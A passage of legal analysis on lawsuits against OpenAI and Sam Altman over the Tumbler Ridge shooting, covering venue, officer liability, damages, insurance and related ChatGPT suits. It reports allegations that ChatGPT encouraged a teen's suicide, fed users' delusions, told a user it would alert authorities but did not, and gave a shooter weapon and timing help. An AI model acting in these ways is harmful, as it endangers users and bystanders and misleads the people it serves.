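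Two Ninth Circuit cases show how far the results can differ. In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), the court upheld the dismissal of a suit over a plane crash in New Zealand, even though New Zealand's accident-compensation system barred the victims from suing for ordinary damages there. In *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), it revived a suit by Indigenous Peruvians who blamed a Los Angeles company for polluting their land. The court gave weight to California's interest in providing a place to sue for people harmed by its companies.

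OpenAI's argument resembles the one that won in *Lueck*. In a motion that Weichel quotes, the company says British Columbia's interest in understanding the shooting "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating companies based there. It points to questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and says a court in the province could compel evidence more easily.

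In their November 5 answer, the individual plaintiffs pointed to the California staff who had reviewed the account. They also argued that some families might recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules, McIntyre reports. Their lawyers had already said they chose California partly because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering, according to GX94.

Under *Piper* and *Lueck*, the prospect of lower damages in Canada probably won't be enough to keep the cases in California. The plaintiffs' point about witnesses is stronger, especially for the claims against Altman. The people and records that could show what he knew about the account, and what staff told him before the GPT-4o launch, are in or near San Francisco. The evidence about causation is mostly in British Columbia, but it may be easier for OpenAI to get than it sounds. The school district, many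 of the school's staff and the Province are plaintiffs, so Judge Corley can order them to produce evidence. She can't order RCMP officers or private therapists to do the same.

The Province has also made OpenAI's argument awkward by suing in California. The company is asking the judge, as it did when it tried to seal the chat logs, to protect British Columbia's interests in a way that the provincial government opposes.

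The claims against Altman raise a separate problem, because the British Columbia court must be able to hear them too. A defendant can solve this by agreeing to be sued there, and American judges often make that a condition of dismissal. No public report says whether Altman has agreed. Bot Mutiny refers to "the defendants' forum non conveniens motions", which suggests that he joined them. It would be odd for him to ask for a Canadian court and then dispute its jurisdiction over him.

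The court might have that power even without his consent. British Columbia's jurisdiction statute presumes a sufficient connection when a case concerns a tort, or civil wrong, committed in the province. In *Moran v. Pyle National* (1973), the Supreme Court of Canada let a Saskatchewan court hear a suit over a man's death there against the Ontario company that made the allegedly defective light bulb. That reasoning fits the launch claim better than the referral claim, which concerns a decision in California rather than the sale of a product.

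OpenAI took the opposite position when Canadian news publishers sued it for copyright infringement in Ontario. It argued that the United States was the better place for the case. The Ontario court disagreed in 2025 but dismissed the claims against four of the OpenAI companies. A Canadian court might likewise consider Altman separately from the company.

As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on venue and no reported date for a separate hearing on it. Judge Corley can decide venue before she considers whether the claims are valid. If she sends the cases to Canada, she may never rule on Altman's personal liability.

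### Officers' liability in Canada

A court in British Columbia would probably apply the province's law, because Canadian courts generally apply the law of the place where a tort occurred. Moving the cases there would not automatically end the personal claims against Altman. In *London Drugs v. Kuehne & Nagel* (1992), which began in British Columbia, two warehouse workers damaged a customer's transformer. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the workers themselves owed the customer a duty of care, even though they were doing their employer's work.

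Canadian courts have been less consistent about directors and officers. In *ScotiaMcLeod v. Peoples Jewellers* (1995), Ontario's Court of Appeal said that directors and officers are usually not liable unless their own conduct was wrongful in itself or showed an interest separate from the company's. It let claims proceed against two executives who had allegedly misled investors personally, but not against the other directors. Alberta's Court of Appeal gave more weight to physical injury in *Hall v. Stewart* (2019), where workers were hurt when a staircase collapsed. It held that a director could not avoid liability for his own careless work on the stairs by relying on his company's separate legal status.

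These cases point to roughly the same result as California's participation rule, with Altman more exposed over a launch he allegedly directed than over a refusal that somebody else may have made. Neither the Ontario nor the Alberta decision binds a court in British Columbia, and neither involved an executive who allegedly failed to report a stranger.

The plaintiffs might find it easier to keep Altman in the case at the start in a Canadian court than in an American one. Canadian judges strike out a claim only if it plainly has no reasonable chance of success, and they don't apply the American requirement that the alleged facts make the claim plausible. Plaintiffs must still allege what an officer did, so Altman's title alone would not be enough.

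The plaintiffs would also have more reason to name Altman in British Columbia, where a plaintiff can question each opposing party before trial but ordinarily only one representative of a company. If Altman were not a defendant, they might have to choose between questioning him and questioning someone who had read the shooter's chats.

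## The $1 billion figure and who would pay

Jay Edelson, the plaintiffs' lead American lawyer, gave the $1 billion figure to reporters on April 29, 2026. The figure isn't in the complaint in *M.G. v. Altman*, and Edelson did not say how much of it, if any, should come from Altman. Most of a sum that large would probably have to be punitive damages, which a jury adds to punish a defendant. If Altman lost, OpenAI would probably pay whatever he owed, except perhaps punitive damages against him personally.

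### Where the figure comes from

Edelson was describing what he would ask a jury for. Chiang reports that he gave Maya Gebala's injuries as an example, predicted that jurors would send "a very strong message to OpenAI", and said "we'll certainly be asking for more than a billion dollars". He could have meant her case alone or all seven suits that his firm filed that day. He more likely meant all seven, because he offered her case only as an example and Chiang took him to mean the whole legal action. But he also spoke of "the jury", and seven separate suits could go to seven juries.

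The remark does not single out Altman. Edelson said that even a billion-dollar award was "not going to make a big dent on their financials", meaning OpenAI's. The company had valued itself at US$852 billion the month before, so the award would equal about 0.1 percent of its valuation, although a valuation isn't cash. He said the main goal was to make OpenAI take a dangerous product off the market.

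CP24's headline, *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit*, was firmer than the article's text, which said only that the plaintiffs would "likely be seeking" more than that amount. A video caption on the same page described a "$1B lawsuit" that the families had already filed.

The only sum the M.G. complaint names is $75,000, the amount a case like this must exceed for a federal court to hear it. That figure doesn't indicate what the case is worth. Plaintiffs' lawyers in California are used to omitting the amount because state courts don't allow one in an injury complaint, and a federal judgment can exceed what the complaint requested.

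The figure also predates most of the litigation. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims in September, and there are now 41. The September plaintiffs were not shot, so their suits would not raise the figure in proportion to their number.

### Compensation in California

Compensation covers economic and non-economic losses. Economic loss is the money an injury costs the person. *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026) reports that the shooting allegedly left Gebala paralyzed on one side of her body. Expert witnesses would estimate the cost of decades of care and her lost future income, then convert the total into a single payment today.

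Non-economic loss covers pain, disfigurement and the loss of an ordinary life. California has no general limit on damages for it, so this part of an award depends heavily on the jury. The state does cap these damages in medical malpractice cases, at $470,000 in 2026 for an injury that isn't fatal. That cap might apply to a psychotherapist who failed to warn of a violent patient, but it wouldn't apply to OpenAI, because the company has no license, even if Judge Corley accepted that ChatGPT had acted as the shooter's therapist.

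In a death case, the family can recover for the loss of the victim's love and companionship, but not for their own grief. Jurors may find it hard to separate the two. The economic loss is usually small when the victim is a child who supported nobody.

The M.G. complaint asks for joint and several liability, under which a plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one defendant. California allows this for economic losses, but voters abolished it for non-economic losses in 1986. Under section 1431.2 of the Civil Code, each defendant owes only a share of non-economic damages proportional to their fault.

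That rule could cost the plaintiffs a lot of money, because the shooter's share of the fault counts too. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man sued a bar after he was attacked in its parking lot. The jury put 75 percent of the fault on the attacker, 20 percent on the bar and 5 percent on the victim. The bar had to pay only 20 percent of the non-economic damages, even though better security might have prevented the attack. A jury could easily put most of the fault for the Tumbler Ridge shooting on Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18 and presumably left little money to collect.

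There is an exception for intentional wrongs. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), a jury found that a sheriff's deputy had committed battery against a man who died after deputies restrained him, and assigned the deputy 20 percent of the fault. The Supreme Court of California held the deputy liable for all of the family's non-economic damages. The exception applies only to a defendant who acted intentionally himself, so Altman would not lose the benefit of section 1431.2 just because the shooter did.

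This helps explain why the complaint accuses Altman and OpenAI of aiding and abetting, even though the claim is hard to prove. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, so a court could well treat it as an intentional wrong. A defendant found liable for it might then owe the shooter's share as well.

### Punitive damages

Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with oppression, fraud or malice. That is a higher standard of proof than the one for compensation. Carelessness is not enough, but she doesn't have to show that anyone wanted her hurt, because malice includes "despicable" conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety.

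*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) is probably the closest California model for the launch claim. Richard Grimshaw, 13, was badly burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the fixes were cheap, but management went ahead with production. The jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut that to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award.

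The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs don't yet have evidence as strong as those crash tests. To show that Altman's decision was despicable, they would probably need proof that staff had warned him about violent users, not just asked for more time.

Subdivision (b) of section 3294 makes Altman's conduct important to the case against OpenAI. A company pays punitive damages, unlike compensation, only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or ratified the malicious act, or knowingly kept on an employee who was a danger to others. Altman is an officer, so the plaintiffs could use proof that he knowingly rushed a dangerous product to market to win punitive damages from OpenAI, even if Judge Corley had dismissed him as a defendant.

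Other executives could fill the same role. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the Supreme Court of California defined managing agents as employees with enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately set company policy, and found that a manager of eight convenience stores qualified. Chris Lehane and Jason Kwon would very likely count as officers or managing agents. Kwon's statement that his own departments set and apply the referral standards may help Altman more than it helps the company, because it places the policy under another senior executive.

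If a junior manager refused the referral, the plaintiffs would need to show that someone senior ratified the refusal. One of the September complaints alleges that Altman did. In *College Hospital v. Superior Court* (1994), the court held that ratification requires actual knowledge of both the conduct and its outrageous nature. An executive who heard only that a borderline case had fallen short of the threshold would not have that knowledge.

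The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when the compensation is already large, an equal amount may be the most a court should allow. It also said that a defendant's wealth can't justify an otherwise unconstitutional award. Edelson's observation that OpenAI would hardly notice a billion dollars might therefore persuade a jury, but it would not be enough to uphold the award on appeal.

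To reach a $1 billion total, the plaintiffs would need $500 million in compensation if punitive damages equaled compensation, $200 million if they were four times compensation, and $100 million if they were nine times. The seven April plaintiffs together could conceivably reach the lower figures, but one plaintiff alone would need an extraordinary verdict.

Juries sometimes award such sums, but the awards rarely stand. In 2019 a jury in Oakland ordered Monsanto to pay just over $2 billion to Alva and Alberta Pilliod, a couple who blamed its weedkiller for their cancer. The trial judge reduced the total to about $87 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld that figure. Even if a jury awarded Edelson's clients a billion dollars, they might never receive that much.

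He also could not ask one jury to punish OpenAI for the whole massacre. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. A jury hearing Gebala's case alone could consider the harm to other victims in judging how bad OpenAI's conduct was, but could not increase the award to punish OpenAI for harming them.

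The death cases are also limited because California doesn't allow punitive damages in a wrongful-death claim. In *Grimshaw*, the family of the Pinto's driver, Lilly Gray, who died of her burns, sought punitive damages and failed to get them. The victim's estate can seek them in a separate claim, but ordinarily only if the victim survived the injury for at least a short time. Five of the seven April suits concern people who died, and some may have died at once. That would make Gebala's case the natural one for a large punitive award, and may be why Edelson chose it as his example.

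Punitive damages would also bring Altman's finances into the case, because California requires evidence of what a defendant can afford so that the award punishes him without ruining him. Forbes has listed Altman as a billionaire since 2024, mainly because of investments outside OpenAI. Any punitive award against him would be separate from any against the company, and joint and several liability would not apply.

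### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a jury awards one severely injured child $20 million for economic loss and $50 million for pain and suffering. It assigns 60 percent of the fault to the shooter, 30 percent to OpenAI and 10 percent to Altman, and finds that OpenAI and Altman were negligent but did nothing intentional.

The child can collect the full $20 million for economic loss from either OpenAI or Altman. Of the $50 million for pain and suffering, the shooter's share is $30 million, OpenAI's is $15 million and Altman's is $5 million. OpenAI also owes Altman's $5 million because it employs him, so it owes up to $40 million in total. Altman owes up to $25 million. These totals overlap, so the child can collect at most $40 million from the two combined. She loses the shooter's $30 million unless the shooter's estate can pay it.

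The second half of the example adds punitive damages of $80 million against OpenAI and $10 million against Altman. OpenAI's punitive damages are twice the compensation it owes, a ratio that a court might reduce.

| Part of the award | Jury's figure | Most OpenAI could owe | Most Altman could owe | Most the child could collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
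| Pain and suffering | $50 million | $20 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| **Total without punitive damages** | **$70 million** | **$40 million** | **$25 million** | **$40 million** |
| Punitive damages against OpenAI | $80 million | $80 million | None | $80 million |
| Punitive damages against Altman | $10 million | None | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Total with punitive damages** | **$160 million** | **$120 million** | **$35 million** | **$130 million** |

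Without punitive damages, naming Altman as a defendant adds nothing to what the child can collect. If the jury had cleared him and assigned his 10 percent to the company, she would still get $40 million. If it had assigned his share to the shooter, she would get $35 million.

A finding that Altman had aided and abetted the shooter would change the result much more. He could then owe all $50 million for pain and suffering, and OpenAI, as his employer, would probably owe the same amount. The child could collect the full $70 million in compensation, $30 million more than under the negligence verdict.

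### What British Columbia would allow

John Rice, one of the plaintiffs' Canadian lawyers, told Mach that Canadian damages are "massively dwarfed by the opportunity for damages available in California". Gebala's family withdrew their British Columbia suit before joining the California litigation.

The difference is greatest for parents whose children died. Under British Columbia's *Family Compensation Act* (1996), a spouse, parent or child of the victim can recover damages "proportioned to the injury resulting from the death", along with medical and funeral expenses. The province's courts have long read this as compensation for financial loss. A husband who relied on his wife's salary can therefore recover substantial damages, but the parents of a 12-year-old usually can't. The Act doesn't list brothers and sisters among those who can recover.

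The plaintiffs' Canadian law firm says that the murdered children's estates can't sue OpenAI in British Columbia and that most of their families could recover nothing, according to Chiang. However, families that paid for a funeral could recover funeral costs.

Lawyers in the province had complained about the Act for years before the shooting. In a policy recommendation, CBABC's *Family Compensation Act*, the provincial branch of the Canadian Bar Association called the lack of bereavement damages "offensive and inexplicable" to families and said that most of Canada does better. A 2024 provincial bill sponsored by Mike Bernier, whose district included Tumbler Ridge, would have added compensation for grief and for lost guidance, care and companionship, subject to limits set by regulation. The Act as it stood in May 2025 did not include this change.

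For a survivor like Gebala, the main difference is the cap on damages for pain and suffering. The Supreme Court of Canada set it at C$100,000 in *Andrews v. Grand & Toy* (1978), a case about a young man left quadriplegic by a traffic accident. Adjusted for inflation, the cap is now a little under C$500,000. The court reasoned that no sum can make up for such an injury, so the law should concentrate on paying for proper care, and the court did not cap damages for that care.

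In British Columbia, a victim who was not at fault can generally collect her entire loss, including pain and suffering, from any defendant who was at fault. That rule is more generous than California's. The child in the worked example could therefore recover her $20 million in economic loss in British Columbia, plus roughly US$350,000 for pain and suffering. In California she could collect $20 million for economic loss and another $20 million for pain and suffering. The comparison assumes the same economic loss in both places, although a Canadian judge might well value it lower.

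Punitive damages are also much smaller in Canada. The plaintiffs' firm put the largest award in the country's history at $1.5 million. That figure is too low for class actions, since a Quebec judge ordered three tobacco companies to pay about C$131 million in punitive damages in one in 2015. The firm may have meant suits by individuals. Either way, the plaintiffs could not expect $1 billion in Canada.

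Even if the cases stay in California, Judge Corley could apply British Columbia's law on damages, including the Canadian limits. The plaintiffs' best precedent is *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), in which the family of a Mexican man killed in a California car crash sued Californian defendants. Mexican law would have limited the damages, but the Supreme Court of California applied California law, reasoning that Mexico had no interest in protecting Californians from paying Mexican residents in full.

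British Columbia seems to have just as little interest in protecting OpenAI, especially since the Province is suing the company too. But the crash in *Hurtado* happened in California. Because the man in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010) had been exposed to asbestos at an Oklahoma refinery, the same court applied an Oklahoma law that barred his claim, even though the manufacturer came from elsewhere. OpenAI can likewise argue that British Columbia's law should determine what people injured there can recover.

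### Whether OpenAI would cover Altman

A company indemnifies an officer when it pays his legal costs, settlements or judgments. Delaware's corporation statute permits this in a suit by outsiders if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed his conduct served the company's interests or at least did not oppose them. The company can pay his lawyers during the case, provided he promises to repay the money if he turns out not to qualify. If he wins, it must reimburse his defense costs.

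Altman could easily qualify under those rules if a verdict found him merely negligent, since a person can be careless in good faith. Qualifying would be harder after a finding of malice. Under the statute, losing a case does not prove bad faith, so OpenAI would have to decide whether he qualified. Directors who are not parties to the case, independent lawyers or the shareholders normally make that decision for a serving officer.

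OpenAI ran its business through limited liability companies under a nonprofit when it launched GPT-4o and when it decided against a referral. Delaware lets such companies indemnify people against "any and all claims and demands whatsoever", subject to any limits in their own agreements. An agreement from that period could therefore protect Altman more broadly than the corporation statute does.

No public report describes what OpenAI has promised Altman in its bylaws or any contract. Large companies commonly turn the permission in Delaware law into an obligation, because few people would otherwise take the job. OpenAI has very likely done the same.

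California law may also require OpenAI to cover Altman's losses. Under section 2802 of the state's Labor Code, an employer must cover an employee's losses from doing their job, even if they were following unlawful instructions, unless they believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful. Employees can't waive this right. The law is mainly for ordinary workers, but a chief executive is usually an employee too. OpenAI could still dispute whether the law covers punitive damages for Altman's own malice.

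### Insurance

Directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when executives are sued over how they run a company, would probably not help much. Those policies usually exclude claims for bodily injury and death because the company's general liability policy is expected to cover them. General liability policies often protect executives for accidents connected with their work, but insurers have begun adding exclusions for generative AI.

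OpenAI's insurance looks small next to the sums under discussion. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person put the amount much lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that it fell far short of the potential losses. The report appeared four months before the shooting and was largely about copyright suits, so it doesn't show whether the policy covers deaths or protects Altman.

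According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI was considering setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors to cover legal claims itself. That would protect Altman only to the extent that the company chose or was obliged to indemnify him. Investors, rather than an insurer, would also be paying for claims over the launch and referral decisions.

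Section 533 of California's Insurance Code also bars insurers from covering a loss that the insured person caused by a willful act, and the state's courts don't allow insurance to pay punitive damages. In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), an insurer had turned down a chance to settle before trial, and the jury then awarded punitive damages against the company it insured. The Supreme Court of California held that the company could not recover those damages from the insurer, even if the insurer had handled the case badly.

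Altman might avoid those limits if Delaware law governed the policy. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), insurers argued that California's rule on willful acts excused them from paying for fraud by David Murdock, the chief executive of Dole, a food company based in California. Dole was a Delaware corporation, so the Delaware Supreme Court applied Delaware law and found no public policy against insuring fraud. OpenAI's position is similar, but the decision would help Altman only if he had a policy that covered injuries.

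Altman is therefore most likely to pay out of his own pocket if a jury awards punitive damages against him personally. Even then, OpenAI might try to reimburse him, and a court might have to decide whether California allows a company to cover punitive damages awarded against its chief executive.

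## Other ChatGPT lawsuits that name Altman

At least nine lawsuits over ChatGPT had already named Altman as a defendant when the first Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs sued him on April 29, 2026. The earlier suits mainly blame him for rushing out GPT-4o. The Tumbler Ridge complaints repeat that allegation and add a new one, that he had a part in not reporting a user to the police. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general also sued him, partly under a consumer-protection law that can apply even if nobody was physically hurt.

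### The earlier suits

Edelson PC, the firm behind the April suits, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. Its clients were Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April 2025. According to the firm, they allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and encouraged his suicide. Their complaint accuses Altman of moving up GPT-4o's launch and overruling safety staff who wanted more time.

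In November 2025 two other groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in California state courts. Four are about suicides, and in the other three the plaintiffs say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. One of these plaintiffs, Allan Brooks of Ontario, had never finished high school when ChatGPT allegedly persuaded him that he had broken modern digital cryptography. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) says he bought a paid subscription because ChatGPT told him he needed one to develop his theory. Another, Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin, needed psychiatric treatment after ChatGPT encouraged his ideas about faster-than-light travel.

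Brooks and Irwin may have more trouble holding Altman personally liable than the Raines, because their alleged injuries were mainly psychological.

The suit most like the Tumbler Ridge cases came in December 2025, when Edelson PC sued on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, 83. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and himself at their home in Connecticut. The estate alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his paranoid belief that she was a threat to him. Like the victims in Tumbler Ridge, she was harmed by someone else's use of ChatGPT. The estate sued Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, and accused Altman of overriding safety objections to release the product.

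The table also includes two later suits from Florida.

| Suit | Filed | Alleged harm | Court | What Altman allegedly did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | August 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old user | California state court | Brought forward the GPT-4o launch and overruled safety staff |
| Brooks, Irwin and five others | November 2025 | Four suicides and three cases of delusions | California state courts | Rushed out GPT-4o after shortened safety testing |
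| Adams estate | December 2025 | Killing of a woman by her son, a user | California state court | Overrode safety objections |
| State of Florida | June 2026 | Deception of consumers, violence, self-harm and addiction | Florida state court | Chose ChatGPT's features, promoted it and overruled safety staff |
| Mall | July 2026 | Injury to a bystander in the Florida State University shooting | Federal court in Florida | Directed, approved, ratified or controlled major decisions about ChatGPT |

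These rows cover 11 suits. Another victim of the Florida State University shooting has filed a complaint that describes Altman's role in the same words as Mall's complaint. With the 41 Tumbler Ridge cases, that makes at least 53 suits against him. The true number is probably higher. Edelson PC filed a suit in April 2026 for Jane Doe, who says ChatGPT helped her former partner harass her, but the firm's summary doesn't list the defendants, so he may be one of them.

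Suits that leave Altman out, like the one the Gebala family first filed in British Columbia, are harder to count, so the share of all ChatGPT injury suits that name him is uncertain. But lawyers from several firms were naming him in California suits well before April 2026.

The number of suits that name Altman is a poor measure of the evidence against him, because lawyers can copy the description of his part in the launch from an earlier complaint with almost no effort.

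### What the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs added

Five of the nine claims in *M.G. v. Altman* have counterparts in the Raine suit: the two design claims, the two warning claims and the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The other four, including the claim over the failure to call the police, do not.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs adopted almost all of the Raines' account of Altman's role in the GPT-4o launch, but it fits the Raines' case better. Adam Raine died 11 months after the launch, while the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened 21 months after it. Adam's parents also don't have to explain why a third person committed a crime. If a judge found the link between Altman's haste and Adam's death too remote, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have little chance of proving a link to the shooting.

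The complaints also differ slightly on Altman's role. The M.G. complaint alleges that he moved the launch date himself. Florida's complaint alleges that "Defendants" moved it and that Altman personally overruled the safety staff who wanted more time to test. It cites a 2024 news article for an employee's remark that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew the product was safe, but it cites no source for the claim that Altman overruled the staff.

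The earlier suits contain nothing like the referral decision because most of them are about people who harmed themselves, and OpenAI did not report such cases to the police. Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) quotes the company's August 2025 policy: "We are currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement". OpenAI gave users' privacy as its reason.

Two suits more closely resemble the Tumbler Ridge cases. Joshua Enneking's family, one of the seven that sued in November 2025, alleges that ChatGPT said it would alert the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans for suicide, but then didn't alert them. In the Doe suit, OpenAI's safety system allegedly flagged the former partner for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account.

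Neither allegation is about Altman. Doe's could help him, because if an ordinary reviewer could restore an account flagged for mass-casualty weapons, OpenAI may not have sent such cases to its chief executive. But restoring an account is a different decision from refusing a request to call the police.

Florida sued a month after the first Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs but didn't repeat their allegation about the police. Its complaint mentions Van Rootselaar only as one of several violent users and as a user of GPT-4o.

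### Florida's case against Altman

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued Altman and five OpenAI companies on June 1, 2026, in Highlands County. It was the first suit by a state against OpenAI, according to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026). OpenAI denied enabling violence and pointed to its safety measures. Uthmeier told reporters that the state had named Altman because he was "very central" to pushing some of ChatGPT's features, GDN Online reports.

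Nine of the complaint's ten counts are against Altman. Four rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which prohibits unfair, deceptive and unconscionable business conduct. The other five are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, inadequate warnings and public nuisance (harm to the community's health or safety).

The consumer-protection law applies to people as well as companies. Like California's participation rule, Florida's courts require proof that an individual defendant took a direct part in the improper conduct. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a state appeals court explained that a plaintiff who can show this doesn't need to pierce the corporate veil. Florida therefore has to connect Altman to particular business practices, but not to a particular user.

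That is a major advantage over the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who need to show what he knew about one account or how his haste led to one attack. Florida can rely on his public statements. It quotes him promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", for example, and argues that OpenAI's marketing hid how unreliable ChatGPT was. He took a direct part in that promotion. His lawyers can answer that the statement was ordinary sales talk about the model's intelligence, not its safety.

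The state can also seek a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, which requires proving only that a defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court treated each misled user as a separate violation, 100,000 of them could produce a penalty of $1 billion, but the court might count far fewer violations.

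The same law would do little to help families like those in Tumbler Ridge because it excludes claims for personal injury or death. For those harms, Florida relies on negligence and product liability claims, where it faces many of the same causation problems as the private plaintiffs.

### The evidence about his conduct

Florida's complaint covers Altman's character in much more detail than the reported Tumbler Ridge complaints do. It devotes 31 paragraphs to his career, drawing heavily on an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Several concern disputes at his first company, Loopt, and at the start-up investor Y Combinator. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use someone's past dishonesty to prove that he acted the same way again, so most of this material would probably never reach a jury. Altman has called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person".

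The more relevant allegations concern safety reviews at OpenAI. At a board meeting in December 2022, Altman allegedly said that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. The board asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. In 2023 he allegedly told OpenAI's president that, according to legal advice, another model didn't need a safety review. According to the complaint, the company's general counsel was "confused where sam got that impression".

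If these accounts are accurate, Altman dealt personally with safety approvals before major releases. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could use the accounts to support their allegations about the launch. The accounts are weaker support for the referral claim, which does not concern a product release.

Florida also quotes an interview Altman gave at the TED conference on the day Adam Raine died, in which he described learning to build safe systems by releasing them to the public "while the stakes are relatively low". The interview is useful evidence of his general approach because it doesn't depend on an anonymous source. But he gave it 11 months after the GPT-4o launch, and it doesn't show what staff had told him about that model's risks.

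The September suits from Tumbler Ridge accuse Chris Lehane's team of refusing to call the police. Florida describes Lehane as Altman's crisis-communications manager in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. This suggests the two men were working closely together 19 months before the referral decision, which makes it a little more plausible that Lehane would have told Altman about a serious dispute if he knew about it. OpenAI denies that Lehane knew about it.

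The complaint repeatedly accuses Altman of lying, yet the fraudulent misrepresentation count is the only one that leaves him out. The state was probably being careful, because that count is about OpenAI's advertising to families, including the statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and the complaint doesn't attribute those words to Altman.

### Whether Florida's courts have power over him

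Altman lives in San Francisco, so he has no realistic basis for disputing the California courts' power over him. He does have one in Florida, where a judge must decide whether a state statute covers what he did and whether he has enough connection with Florida for a suit there to be fair under the US Constitution.

Florida's complaint says Altman took part in conduct that reached Florida and affected people there, but it describes no trip to the state and no decision aimed specifically at it. Mall's complaint is even more general. It says the court has jurisdiction over him because he "participated in, approved, directed, ratified, or controlled" the conduct in the case, without specifying which of those he did.

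The Supreme Court of Florida rejected a similar attempt in *Doe v. Thompson* (1993). The victim of an attack at a convenience store had sued the head of the chain's Texas-based parent company over poor security. The court held that Florida had no power over him, because anything he did about security took place outside the state and was part of his job. But it said that an officer who commits fraud or other intentional misconduct could be sued in Florida.

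Uthmeier's office can argue that Altman falls within that exception because it accuses him of "reckless and willful conduct". But the exception requires intentional misconduct, while the state's consumer-protection law treats someone as acting willfully if he should have known better. The office also left Altman out of the fraud count, which makes the exception harder to use.

The state can point to *Calder v. Jones* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court let the actress Shirley Jones sue two Florida journalists in California over a National Enquirer article. They had written and edited it in Florida but aimed it at her in California. The court also said that their employer's contacts with California didn't automatically count as theirs. ChatGPT's millions of users in Florida therefore give the state a strong argument for jurisdiction over OpenAI but a much weaker one for jurisdiction over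 Altman.

There is no public report that Altman has challenged the Florida courts' jurisdiction over him. Two cofounders of another AI company challenged a Florida federal court's jurisdiction over them in 2025, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025).

A challenge could be somewhat risky for him. If he supported it with a sworn statement about what he had and hadn't done, the state could respond with its own evidence and might persuade the judge to let it question him on that subject. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could then compare his answers with what OpenAI has told Judge Corley.

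### The Florida State University case

Elizabeth Mall sued in federal court in Tallahassee on July 14, 2026. She was one of the bystanders hurt when Phoenix Ikner opened fire at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, killing two people. Mall's complaint alleges that ChatGPT identified weapons from images Ikner uploaded, explained how to use them, and told him when the student union was busy. It also alleges that ChatGPT discussed how many victims an attack would need to draw national attention.

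Mall's case is closer to the Tumbler Ridge suits than the suicide cases are, because a user shot other people at a school. She also complains that OpenAI failed to report him. But her introduction blames the OpenAI companies, not Altman, for reducing safety testing and releasing the model too early. Her description of Altman's role would fit almost any chief executive, and she must meet the same federal pleading standard as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. Their allegations about the launch are considerably stronger than hers, unless she adds a more specific act by Altman.

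### Rulings on Altman's position

The only reported ruling in Florida's suit was about which court should hear it. OpenAI had moved the suit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Florida asked for the suit to be returned to state court. One count relies on alleged violations of a federal children's privacy law, but Florida expressly states in the complaint that it is bringing no federal claims.

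In September the federal court sent the suit back to Highlands County. It held that the state's consumer-protection claims didn't become a federal case just because they relied on a violation of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The ruling didn't address whether Altman could be personally liable or whether Florida had jurisdiction over him. A state judge will decide those questions without applying the federal requirement that a complaint's allegations be plausible.

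On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without safeguards from third parties and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. There is no reported decision on that request. An order that named Altman, unlike one against OpenAI alone, could still apply if he left to develop AI elsewhere, depending on its wording.

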